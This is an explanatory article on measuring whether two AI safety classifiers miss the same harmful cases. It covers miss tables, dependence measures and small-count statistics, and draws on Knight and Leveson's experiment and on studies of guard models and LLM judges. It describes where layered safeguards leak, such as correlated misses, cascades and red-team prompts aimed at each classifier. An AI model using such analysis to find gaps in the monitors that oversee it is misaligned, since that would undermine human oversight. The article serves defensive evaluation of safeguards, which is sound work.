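# Measuring whether two safety classifiers miss the same cases when joint misses are rare

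## Two classifiers and the cases both let through

A safety classifier labels an input, output or action as harmful or acceptable. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these classifiers to stop a model from answering a dangerous request or running a destructive command. A harmful case that a classifier lets through is called a miss, or false negative. Many systems use two or more classifiers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A harmful case that both classifiers in a pair let through is a joint miss.

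The second classifier adds less protection if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. This tendency is hard to measure because good classifiers miss few cases. A test set of ordinary size may contain one or two joint misses, or none, and the usual statistics of association are unreliable with counts that small.

### Why systems use more than one classifier

Safety classifiers come in several kinds. A guard model is a language model trained to sort text against a safety policy. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the material along with instructions to return a verdict. A probe applies a simple formula to the internal activations of the model it guards, which takes far less compute than running a guard model or a judge. A rule filter matches patterns in the text and need not involve a model. Many classifiers produce a score and flag whatever passes a threshold, and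 a threshold that catches more harmful cases also blocks more harmless ones. A developer who cannot make one classifier any stricter can still add another, but the second one adds its own false alarms.

Engineers call the use of several safeguards defence in depth. The standard argument for it, given in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's response, so that the first could also block attempts to get around the second. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied a stack for AI agents, made up of 174 text-matching rules and four LLM judges that check each action before it runs.

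The case for such designs usually rests on multiplying miss rates. Suppose classifier A misses 2% of harmful cases and classifier B misses 3%. If their misses are independent, B should miss 3% of the cases that A missed. The pair then lets through 3% of 2%, which is 0.06%, or six in every ten thousand harmful cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same calculation to ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and get a joint failure rate of one in ten billion. They then suppose that the ten always fail together, in which case the joint rate is one in ten, so nine of the safeguards add nothing.

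For A and B, the joint miss rate can be at most 2%, because the pair cannot let through more than the better classifier does alone. It reaches 2% if B misses everything that A misses. Knowing only that the individual miss rates are 2% and 3%, we can place the joint rate anywhere between 0 and 2%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.06%, which is just one possible value in that range. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) make the same point about safety-critical engineering in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, we cannot conclude from this alone that both fail together once in a million.

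### The miss table

To find where in the range a pair lies, a tester runs both classifiers on the same n harmful cases and sorts the cases into four cells. The cells count the cases that both miss (a), only A misses (b), only B misses (c), and neither misses (d). The example from here on is an invented test with 1,000 harmful cases, of which A misses 20, B misses 30, and both miss none.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
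|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | a = 0 | b = 20 | 20 |
| **A catches** | c = 30 | d = 950 | 980 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The totals at the edges give each classifier's marginal miss rate, the share of harmful cases it misses whether or not the other also misses them. This rate is (a + b)/n = 20/1,000 = 2% for A and (a + c)/n = 30/1,000 = 3% for B. The joint miss rate is a/n, which is zero here.

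Two classifiers miss cases independently when their joint miss rate equals the product of their separate miss rates. Equivalently, B misses the same share of the cases A missed as of the cases A caught. This definition applies to the true rates, which a tester would find with unlimited cases. Rates measured on a finite sample will vary around them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate for any two safeguards as the product of their separate rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between their failures. Multiplying the separate rates alone treats that term as zero.

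We can also calculate the number of joint misses expected if A and B are independent. It is (a + b)(a + c)/n, which for the example is 20 × 30/1,000 = 0.6. The observed count must be a whole number, so even if A and B are exactly independent, the tester will see 0, 1, or occasionally 2 or more joint misses. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from this.

### What belongs in the table

Only harmful cases belong in the table, because a classifier cannot miss harm that isn't there. Yang's test set held 1,119 labelled actions, but the analysis of misses uses only the 560 that a gate should block. Including harmless cases would make the two classifiers' misses seem more closely related than they are. Suppose the tester added 9,000 harmless requests to cell d of the example because neither classifier "missed" them. The marginal miss rates would drop to 0.2% and 0.3%, and the expected number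 of joint misses would drop from 0.6 to 0.06. A single joint miss, unremarkable before, would then be about 17 times the number expected by chance.

The tester must also decide what counts as a miss. Some classifiers can return a third verdict, "review", which passes the case to a human. One of Yang's judges did so on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Whether the tester counts these as catches or misses depends on whether they trust that a human will actually review them. Changing how they were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

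Both classifiers must judge the same input, and security testing often breaks this condition. A red team (testers who play the attacker) will typically write one prompt to beat classifier A and a different one to beat classifier B, both asking for the same forbidden thing. If both succeed, the team has shown that it can get the request past either classifier. It has not found a joint miss, because A might well have caught the prompt that beat B. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish the two results. They also separate both from the success rate of an attacker who works against the combined system.

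Logs from a live system have a related gap. If B runs only on the cases A let through, the logs don't show how B would have classified the rest, so only the sum of c and d is known. Running both classifiers on every test case with blocking switched off fixes this.

Cell a counts all the cases that get through if either classifier can block a case by itself, but not if the classifiers form a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which the first classifier screens all traffic and sends what it flags, about a tenth, to a second one, which decides. The second is more accurate but uses more computation. This design saves computation and reduces wrongful refusals, but a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. In a cascade, A and B from the example would let through a + b + c = 50 cases in 1,000, which includes the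 cases only one of them misses. Everything below assumes that either classifier can block a case by itself.

Someone testing two classifiers fixes only n, the number of cases. The totals of 20 and 30 are results, and another thousand cases from the same source might give 17 and 34. In a clinical trial, by contrast, the investigators decide how many patients get the drug and how many get the placebo, so one pair of totals is fixed in advance. If the classifier cases are drawn independently, the four counts follow a multinomial distribution. Each case falls into one of four cells with probabilities p₁ to p₄, and the probability of a given table is n!/(a! b! c! d!) × p₁ᵃ p₂ᵇ p₃ᶜ p₄ᵈ. Near-copies of one prompt violate the independence assumption. Statisticians developed many of the standard methods for sparse tables with trials in mind, and those methods sometimes need to be adapted for classifier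 tests.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The question is older than AI safety. In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The case for this approach relied on the multiplication argument, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241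 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures were independent, we would expect from the individual failure rates that two or more programs would fail on the same input about 127 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

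Pairs of versions differed enormously, however. Knight and Leveson published the overlaps between the two universities' programs, and three of them give the range (the last column is simple multiplication):

| Versions | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 | 936 | 325 | 2.1 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
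| 7 and 22 | 71 | 9,656 | 0 | 0.7 |

Version 12 failed on every input that version 7 failed on, so it was worthless as a backup for version 7. Versions 7 and 22 never failed together in a million tests, but we would expect less than one shared failure even if they failed independently. The evidence that they are diverse is therefore about as thin as in the example of A and B.

The result annoyed proponents of the method. Algirdas Avizienis, who had done much to develop the method, and some of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Nearly five years after the first report, Knight and Leveson insisted in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for their programs. By then, a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with programs from a later experiment.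 In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in place of students. They found 429 inputs on which at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with the 115 that independence predicts. The usual explanation for these shared failures is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Redundancy can still reduce failures. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.004%, against 0.07% for single versions. Ron and colleagues also found that voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the experiments show that the benefit can't be inferred from the separate failure rates. It has to be measured, which is difficult when failures are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler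 and Finelli argue that where failures are extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption of independence. Safety classifiers fail far more often than flight software, but a joint miss rate of 0.06% is already low enough that a thousand-case test may produce no joint misses.

### Two questions about one table

A tester can ask whether A and B miss together more often than expected by chance. The tester checks for this dependence by comparing the count a with the count that the margins imply. The tester can also ask how large the joint miss rate could be. This is a question about risk, and it matters just as much to someone who doesn't care whether the classifiers are independent.

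Testing for dependence and estimating the joint miss rate can lead to different conclusions. Knight and Leveson found overwhelming dependence, yet two or more of their programs failed together on only 0.13% of inputs, a rate they could estimate precisely from 1,255 such events. In the example of A and B, there is no sign of excess joint misses, with 0 observed against an expected 0.6. The true joint miss rate could still be 0.2%, more than three times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. A pair with a 0.2% joint miss rate would have no joint misses in 1,000 harmful cases about one time in seven.

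## The odds ratio and other measures of dependence

Many formulas reduce a miss table to a single number for dependence. They all use the same definition of independence, but they can rank two pairs of classifiers differently by dependence, and the differences grow as misses become rarer. In the formulas below, p and q are the marginal miss rates of A and B, and r is their joint miss rate.

Yang tested classifiers on 560 harmful agent actions, and the results give two real tables for trying the formulas. B is the same LLM judge in both tables, while A is the rule filter in the first and a second judge in the other. Yang published each classifier's misses and the joint misses, and the other cells follow by subtraction. A verdict of "review" counts as a catch here.

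| Pair | Both miss (a) | Only A misses (b) | Only B misses (c) | Neither misses (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and judge | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 |
| Two judges | 29 | 30 | 30 | 471 |

The rule filter misses 75 of the actions, and each judge misses 59.

### Extra joint misses

The excess joint miss rate is r − pq, the observed joint rate minus the rate expected under independence. Statisticians call it the covariance of the two miss indicators. The rule filter and the judge share 7 misses where we would expect 7.9, so their excess is −0.16 percentage points. The two judges share 29 where we would expect 6.2, which is about 23 extra joint misses out of 560 harmful actions, or an excess of 4.1 points. A developer who has estimated the joint miss rate by multiplying two miss rates can correct the estimate by adding the excess.

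The excess is always small when misses are rare. For the invented pair that misses 2% and 3%, it cannot exceed 1.94 points even if B misses everything that A misses. The ratio r/(pq) avoids this problem by dividing the observed rate of joint misses by the expected rate. It is 0.89 for the rule filter and judge, and 4.7 for the two judges. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports observed and expected counts for 21 pairs of classifiers. Two guard models, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, jointly missed 163 of 344 requests, against 149 expected, a ratio of 1.09.

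The maximum possible value of this ratio depends on the pair. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so r/(pq) cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate. The maximum is 9.5 for the two judges but only about 1.5 for the two guard models, because they miss so many requests. For two classifiers that each miss one case in a thousand, it is 1,000. A ratio of 1.5 would therefore mean nearly complete overlap for the guard models but almost no overlap for the pair that rarely misses.

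### The share of misses in common

The conditional miss rate is r/p, or a/(a + b), the share of A's misses that B misses too. Under independence it equals q. The judge misses 7 of the 75 actions that the rule filter misses, or 9.3%, slightly less than its overall miss rate of 10.5%. But it misses 29 of the 59 actions that the other judge misses, or 49%.

The share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses, r/p, is probably the most useful number for deciding whether to add a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second classifier lowers the rate of harmful cases getting through by p(1 − r/p), so it helps whenever it catches anything the first one lets through. Correlated misses reduce the benefit but don't remove it. Adding one judge to the other still cuts the misses from 59 to 29, while adding that same judge to the rule filter cuts them from 75 to 7.

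The conditional miss rate depends on which classifier's misses it is calculated over. The judge misses 9.3% of the rule filter's misses, but the rule filter misses 7 of the judge's 59, or 11.9%. The rate also reflects both dependence and B's overall miss rate, q. If B misses half of all cases independently of A, it will miss about half of A's misses, so the tester has to compare the conditional rate with q.

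Reliability engineers use a related quantity, the beta factor, to plan for failures with a common cause, such as a power cut that stops two pumps. In the simplest version, two channels have the same failure rate p. A fraction β of that rate comes from causes that hit both channels, and the rest from causes that hit each separately. Both then fail together at a rate of about βp + (1 − β)²p². Solving this for the two judges gives a β of 0.46, a little below their conditional miss rate of 0.49, which also includes coincidences. When misses are rare, coincidences add little, so the two numbers nearly match. The model cannot represent a pair that fails together less often than chance, so it does not fit the rule filter and judge.

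### The odds ratio and Yule's Q

The odds of a miss are the number of misses divided by the number of catches. Among the 59 actions that the first judge misses, the second misses 29 and catches 30, so the odds are 0.97. Among the 501 actions that the first judge catches, the second misses 30 and catches 471, so the odds are 0.064. Dividing 0.97 by 0.064 gives an odds ratio of 15.2. In terms of the cells, the odds ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), or ad/(bc). For the rule filter and judge, it is (7 × 433)/(68 × 52) = 0.86.

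The odds ratio is 1 when the two classifiers' misses are independent. It falls towards 0 as joint misses disappear, and has no upper limit. An odds ratio of 0.86 from seven joint misses is too close to 1 to show that the rule filter and judge miss the same cases less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Yule's Q converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1. It is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), which equals the odds ratio minus 1, divided by the odds ratio plus 1. Among randomly drawn pairs of cases in which each classifier misses exactly one, Q is the share where both miss the same case minus the share where they miss different cases. It is −0.08 for the rule filter and judge, and 0.88 for the two judges. Q contains the same information as the odds ratio, but it changes little once the odds ratio is large. An odds ratio of 100 gives 0.98, and an odds ratio of 1,000 gives 0.998.

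### Phi and its limits

Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two miss indicators, each coded 0 or 1:

φ = (r − pq)/√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In counts, phi is ad − bc divided by the square root of the product of the four marginal totals. It is about −0.02 for the rule filter and judge and 0.43 for the two judges. If we know phi and the two miss rates, p and q, we can recover the joint miss rate exactly as pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

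Readers expect a correlation to run from −1 to 1, but phi usually has a narrower range. Suppose A is the better classifier, so p is no larger than q. The joint miss rate is largest when B misses everything that A misses, which makes r equal to p and the numerator p(1 − q). Dividing by the denominator gives the upper bound:

φ_max = √(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)))

Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates, p for A and q for B, are equal. When both rates are small and p is the lower one, the maximum of phi is close to √(p/q). If B misses ten times as many cases as A, phi cannot exceed about 0.32, even when B misses every case that A misses.

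At the other end, the joint miss rate cannot go below zero (assuming that p and q add up to less than 100%). Setting r to zero makes the numerator −pq and gives the lower bound:

φ_min = −√(pq/((1 − p)(1 − q)))

The lowest possible phi is −0.025 for miss rates of 2% and 3%, and −0.001 for two classifiers that each miss 0.1%. A phi near zero is therefore very little evidence about whether two good classifiers catch each other's misses, because phi would be near zero even if they never missed the same case.

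Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that this makes phi unsuitable for measuring dependence. They list five properties that a proper measure should have:

- It lies between −1 and 1.
- It is zero only under independence.
- It reaches 1 or −1 exactly when the two events overlap as much or as little as their separate probabilities allow.
- It rises with the overlap if those probabilities stay the same.
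- It treats the two events alike, and changes sign if one event is swapped for its opposite.

Phi fails only the third. Yule's Q has all five, and the odds ratio has equivalent properties on its own scale.

Pohle and colleagues open with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi for vaccination and recovery is 0.23, which sounds weak, but Q is 0.86. Most of the gap arises because so many patients recovered, vaccinated or not, that phi could not have exceeded 0.28. They found the same pattern in a survey of drug use among American teenagers, where phi was close to zero for most pairs of drugs but the proper measures were high.

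They favour a little-known alternative, Cole's coefficient, which divides the excess joint rate by its largest possible value, or by the absolute value of its minimum if the excess is negative. For the smallpox data, Cole's coefficient is 0.83. When dependence is positive, the coefficient equals phi divided by phi's upper bound. Yang also applies this correction to phi to compare pairs with unequal miss rates.

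For safety classifiers, the objection matters most when one classifier is much better than the other. If their miss rates are equal, phi has an upper bound of 1, and for positive dependence it equals Cole's coefficient. Both are 0.43 for the two judges. The lower bound is a problem whether or not the miss rates are equal. The rule filter and judge have 11% fewer joint misses than expected under independence, so Cole's coefficient is −0.11, but phi is close to zero. Pohle and colleagues do recommend phi for checking how close two events are to being the same event. This is the relevant question when comparing a classifier's verdicts with the correct labels.

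### Agreement and underlying scores

Cohen's kappa measures how often two classifiers agree, beyond the agreement expected by chance. It equals (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed share of agreement, (a + d)/n, and P_e is the share expected under independence, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The two judges agree on 89.3% of the actions, compared with 81.1% expected, and their kappa is 0.43. The rule filter and the judge agree on 78.6%, compared with 78.9% expected, and their kappa is about −0.02.

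Raw agreement is useless for rare misses because nearly all of it comes from cases that both classifiers catch. The invented pair agrees on 95% of cases but shares no misses. Kappa corrects for this, but unequal miss rates limit it even more than they limit phi. If A misses 0.1% of cases, B misses 1%, and B misses everything that A misses, phi is 0.31 and kappa is 0.18. When the miss rates are equal, kappa and phi are identical. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a set of forecast-checking tools, lists kappa under another name, the Heidke skill score.

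The tetrachoric correlation is based on a model in which each classifier gives every case a score, the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, and a classifier misses a case when its score falls below a threshold. The two miss rates fix the thresholds. The tetrachoric correlation is then the score correlation that would produce the observed joint miss rate. There is no simple formula for it, so software has to search for the value. It is about −0.04 for the rule filter and judge, and 0.72 for the two judges.

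Pohle and colleagues count the tetrachoric correlation as proper but find its construction somewhat artificial. The construction is less artificial for a probe or a guard model, which often compares a score with a threshold, but harder to justify for a rule filter that either matches a pattern or doesn't. Even for classifiers with scores, a table of misses and catches cannot show whether the scores are normally distributed in the tail, where the rare misses occur.

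### How many independent layers a pair is worth

Yang proposes a measure that translates the joint miss rate into a number of layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the two miss rates, √(pq). The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is:

n_mult = ln r/ln g

If the layers are independent, r equals g² and n_mult is 2. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and r is 0.052, so n_mult is 1.32. Together they let through as much as 1.32 independent judges would. For the rule filter and judge, n_mult is 2.06, just above 2 because they have slightly fewer joint misses than expected under independence. For a stack of k layers, g is the geometric mean of all k miss rates, and n_mult is k if the layers are independent.

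n_mult can exceed 1 even when two classifiers' misses overlap as much as possible. The joint miss rate then equals the smaller miss rate, so the lowest possible n_mult, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(min(p, q))/ln g. The floor is 1 only when the miss rates are equal, and it is 1.06 for the rule filter and judge. Yang also tested a weak blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the harmful actions. Its floor when paired with a judge was at least 1.83, so the pair would have looked nearly independent even if the blocklist had missed everything the judge missed. Yang therefore also reports where n_mult falls between the floor and the value for independence. For the two judges, it is about 32% of the way from the floor to that value.

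Yang did not find an existing measure that does this for joint failures, but the study of extreme events has a very similar one. *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024) uses two coefficients, χ and χ̄, for pairs of variables that both exceed a high threshold. Here p is the probability that a given variable exceeds the threshold, and r is the probability that both do. As the threshold rises, χ is the limit of the conditional rate r/p, and χ̄ is the limit of 2 ln p/ln r − 1. With equal miss rates, the second expression equals 2/n_mult − 1.

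Weather forecasters call this quantity the extreme dependency score. They wanted it because the traditional scores approach trivial values as events become rarer, as Ferro and Stephenson (2011) explain in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. That paper proposes replacements for the extreme dependency score, partly because its value still depends on how common the event is. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (2021) adds that the score's formula is hard to explain to practitioners. A count of layers is easier to explain, but it uses the same logarithms and so also depends on the miss rates.

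### What happens when misses are rare

Suppose two much better classifiers each miss 0.1% of harmful cases, and B misses 10% of the cases that A misses. In a million harmful cases, each would miss 1,000 and both would miss 100. If their misses were independent, we would expect one joint miss. The table compares this hypothetical pair with the two pairs from Yang's data.

| Measure | If independent | Rule filter and judge | Two judges | Rare pair |
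|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess joint miss rate (percentage points) | 0 | −0.16 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| Observed/expected joint misses | 1 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 100 |
| Conditional miss rate | q | 9.3% | 49% | 10% |
| Beta factor | 0 | does not fit | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.86 | 15.2 | 123 |
| Yule's Q | 0 | −0.08 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Phi | 0 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
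| Cole's coefficient | 0 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2 | 2.06 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

The three measures disagree on whether the rare pair is more dependent than the two judges, though all are calculated correctly. The rare pair's odds ratio is eight times as large, its phi is much smaller, and its number of layers is the same. The odds ratio compares B's odds of missing a case that A missed with B's odds of missing a case that A caught. It is large for the rare pair because B almost never misses a case that A caught. Phi is small because, when miss rates are equal, it is close to the share of A's misses that B also misses, which is only a tenth here.

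The two miss rates are equal here, so phi could have reached 1, and its upper bound doesn't explain why it is low. Both phi and Cole's coefficient are 0.10, while Q is 0.98, although Pohle and colleagues class both Cole's coefficient and Q as proper. They note that when two events are equally rare, Q can be close to 1 while Cole's coefficient is much lower. Their five properties rule out some measures but don't determine which of the remaining ones to use.

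The choice has practical consequences when someone carries a result from one miss rate to another. Suppose a developer improves both of Yang's judges until each misses only 0.1% of harmful cases, and assumes that their dependence has stayed the same. The predicted number of joint misses depends on the measure that the developer holds constant:

| Measure held at the two judges' value | Joint misses per million harmful cases |
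|---|---|
| Observed/expected joint misses (4.7) | 5 |
| Odds ratio (15.2) | 15 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers (1.32) | 110 |
| Tetrachoric correlation (0.72) | 180 |
| Phi (0.43) | 430 |

The highest prediction is about 90 times the lowest, and independence would give 1. The original table of 560 actions doesn't show which assumption is right. That depends on whether the cases the improved classifiers still miss are the ones that are hard for both. In the language of extreme events, the question is whether the conditional miss rate levels off above zero or keeps falling as the classifiers improve.

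### For and against the odds ratio

The strongest argument for the odds ratio is that it separates dependence from the miss rates. Multiplying either row or either column of the table by a constant leaves the odds ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels out of ad/(bc). If a tester collects ten times as many of the actions that the first judge misses, and the second judge still misses the same share of them, the table becomes 290, 300, 30 and 471. The odds ratio is still 15.2, but the ratio of observed to expected joint misses drops from 4.7 to 1.7, and phi rises from 0.43 to 0.47. The odds ratio is therefore the natural choice for a test set that deliberately overrepresents one kind of case.

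The odds ratio also has no ceiling that changes with the miss rates, and it stays the same if the two classifiers are swapped. A tester who knows the odds ratio and the two marginal miss rates can work out the whole table of probabilities, including the joint miss rate.

This freedom from the margins is a property of the formula, and a real pair of classifiers may still have a different odds ratio after someone retrains them or moves their thresholds. Pohle and colleagues also point out that no measure can have this property and also be proportional to the excess joint miss rate, as Cole's coefficient is once the direction of dependence and the margins are known. They regard both as natural measures and do not take a strong position on which property matters more.

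Odds ratios are also easy to misread. The second judge misses 49% of the actions that the first judge misses and 6.0% of those it catches, so a miss is 8.2 times as likely among the actions the first judge misses. The odds ratio is 15, which people tend to take to mean that a miss is 15 times as likely. The two ratios are close only if B misses a small share of both the cases A misses and the cases A catches. B often misses a large share of the cases A misses, even when it misses very few cases overall.

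The odds ratio also doesn't measure risk. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of harmful cases and have an odds ratio of 15.2 both miss about 0.12% of cases. Two independent classifiers, whose odds ratio is 1, both miss 1% if each misses 10%, which is about eight times as much. A developer who picked the pair with the lower odds ratio would get the more dangerous one. For deployment decisions, the joint and conditional miss rates are better figures to report, with the odds ratio alongside as evidence of dependence.

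All of these measures describe true rates, but a tester has only estimates. In the invented test of 1,000 cases, with no joint misses where we would expect 0.6 under independence, the estimated odds ratio is 0. Yule's Q, Cole's coefficient and the tetrachoric correlation are all −1, the value for two classifiers that can never miss the same case. The number of layers cannot be estimated because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Phi is −0.025, which is close to its value of 0 under independence but is also the lowest value possible given how many cases each classifier missed.

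## What zero or very few joint misses can tell

The estimated odds ratio, ad/(bc), gives no usable value when a cell of the miss table is empty. If no case gets past both classifiers, a is zero and so is the estimate. Its logarithm, which statisticians use to calculate a margin of error, is then minus infinity. If b or c is zero instead, one classifier's misses all lie within the other's, and the estimate is infinite because the formula divides by zero. If a and b are both zero, A has missed nothing and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

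These extreme values are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the estimate is 0 for versions 7 and 22, which is hardly evidence of anything because we would expect less than one joint failure if the two versions failed independently. The estimate is infinite for versions 7 and 12, whose 71 joint failures are overwhelming evidence of dependence.

The estimate is also unstable when there are a few joint misses. Suppose that A still misses 20 of the 1,000 cases and B still misses 30, and only the overlap changes:

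| Joint misses | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.2 |

None of these values is close to 1, so A and B can't look independent on this measure even if they are. A single joint miss can move the estimate from 0, which suggests that the classifiers never fail together, to 1.7, which suggests that they fail together more often than independent classifiers would.

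### Woolf's standard error

The usual margin of error for an odds ratio comes from a formula that Woolf proposed in 1955 for studies of blood groups and disease. The standard error of the log odds ratio is:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Exponentiating its two ends gives the interval for the odds ratio.

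Each reciprocal in the formula approximates the variance of a count's logarithm. If an event is rare, a count with an expected value of m has a variance of about m. Near m, changing the count by one changes its logarithm by about 1/m, so the variance of the logarithm is about m × (1/m)², or 1/m. The formula adds these variances for the four cells, using the observed counts in place of the expected ones.

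The estimated variance of the log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, so the smallest count contributes the most. With 1 joint miss, 19 and 29 cases missed by only one classifier, and 951 caught by both, the sum is 1/1 + 1/19 + 1/29 + 1/951 = 1.088, nearly all of it from the joint miss. The standard error is therefore 1.04, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.22 to 13. The 951 cases add only 0.001 to the sum, so adding easy cases would hardly narrow the interval. Whatever the other counts are, the interval's upper limit is at least 50 times its lower limit with one joint miss, about 6 times with five, and 2.4 times with twenty.

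With no joint misses, 1/a is infinite and the formula gives no usable interval. The formula also fails when we expect very few joint misses, because it approximates the logarithm of the count with a straight line. If we expect 0.6 joint misses, the count will usually be 0, 1 or 2, whose logarithms are minus infinity, 0 and 0.7, and no straight line fits those values well. Woolf warned that the formula does not apply when any count is small, as Agresti (1999) notes in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*.

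Agresti treats Woolf's interval as covering every possible value when a cell is empty, which makes the interval look more accurate in tests than it is. In one of his settings, an event has a 10% chance of happening to each member of two groups of ten, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true odds ratio 99.99% of the time. But more than half of the tables in this setting have an empty cell, and their intervals contain the true odds ratio only because they include every value.

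Statistical software may give no warning when no finite estimate exists. In *Zero Cells*, a set of lecture notes, Junker (2007) gives an example using a table with two empty cells. The program still reports results, and the only hints of a problem are that it takes 21 rounds of calculation, instead of the 5 it needs for a simpler model, and returns strange estimates with enormous standard errors.

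Leaving out the tables with empty cells is worse. Suppose a team tests many pairs of independent classifiers with the same totals as A and B. About 54% of the pairs will have no joint misses. If the team drops them because their log odds ratios are infinite, the remaining estimates will average about 2.4, and the team will conclude that the classifiers tend to miss the same cases.

In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when comparing ways to estimate odds ratios. They simulated 100,000 tables of 50 observations in each of four settings, and between 0.01% and 12% of the tables had an empty cell. The methods' rankings could shift by up to three places depending on whether the researchers dropped those tables for every method or only for the methods that failed on them. Many analysts avoid dropping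 tables by adding 0.5 to every cell, but the estimate then depends partly on the number they add.

### Zeros that more data would fill

An empty cell may mean that the test was too small or that the combination cannot occur. Junker calls it a sampling zero if the combination has positive probability, so that a large enough sample would contain it. If the combination is impossible, the cell is a structural zero, which Junker calls a fixed zero. The table alone can't distinguish the two kinds of zero, so a tester has to know how the classifiers work.

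Structural zeros can easily occur in cells b and c. Suppose A and B use the same model's score, but A flags anything that scores above 0.5 and B flags only what scores above 0.9. B then misses everything that A misses, so b must be zero and an infinite odds ratio is correct. A structural zero in cell a would mean that the pair catches every possible harmful case. Nobody can guarantee this for open-ended text without blocking almost everything, so we should treat a zero in cell a as a sampling zero unless someone can prove otherwise.

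Sometimes the number of joint misses looks like zero but is unknown. If a company learns that a request was harmful only when at least one classifier flags it, its records will never contain a joint miss. Researchers who estimate the size of a population by sampling it twice have the same problem, because they never see the members that escape both times. In Junker's example, they catch 11 members both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second. If the two captures are independent, about 34 × 43/11 = 133 escaped both times.

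The researchers have to assume independence here because they cannot test it with their data. The same calculation for A and B gives 20 × 30/950 = 0.63 joint misses, regardless of how many harmful requests got past both classifiers. The zero in the running example is more informative than this estimate because the tester knew in advance that all 1,000 cases were harmful and would have seen any joint misses.

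### How surprising is a zero?

If A and B are independent, zero is the most likely number of joint misses. Whichever 20 cases A missed, B's 30 misses are equally likely to be any 30 of the 1,000 cases. The probability that they avoid all of A's misses is 0.54, which is the number of ways to choose 30 cases from the 980 that A caught, divided by the number of ways to choose 30 from all 1,000. The probability of one joint miss is 0.34, of two 0.10, and of three or more 0.02.

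We can do the same calculation for any true odds ratio ψ. Breslow and Day, in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, give the general formula, which for these totals makes the probability of k joint misses proportional to

C(20, k) × C(980, 30 − k) × ψᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Dividing by the sum over all possible values of k gives the probabilities:

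| True odds ratio | No joint misses | Three or more joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 1 (independence) | 54% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 6% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 85% |

Finding zero joint misses is therefore some evidence against strong dependence. Yang's two LLM judges had an odds ratio of 15.2. If A and B were that dependent, the chance of seeing no joint misses in a test with these totals would be less than 1 in 1,000. Exact methods use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the odds ratio, which Woolf's formula can't do when a is zero.

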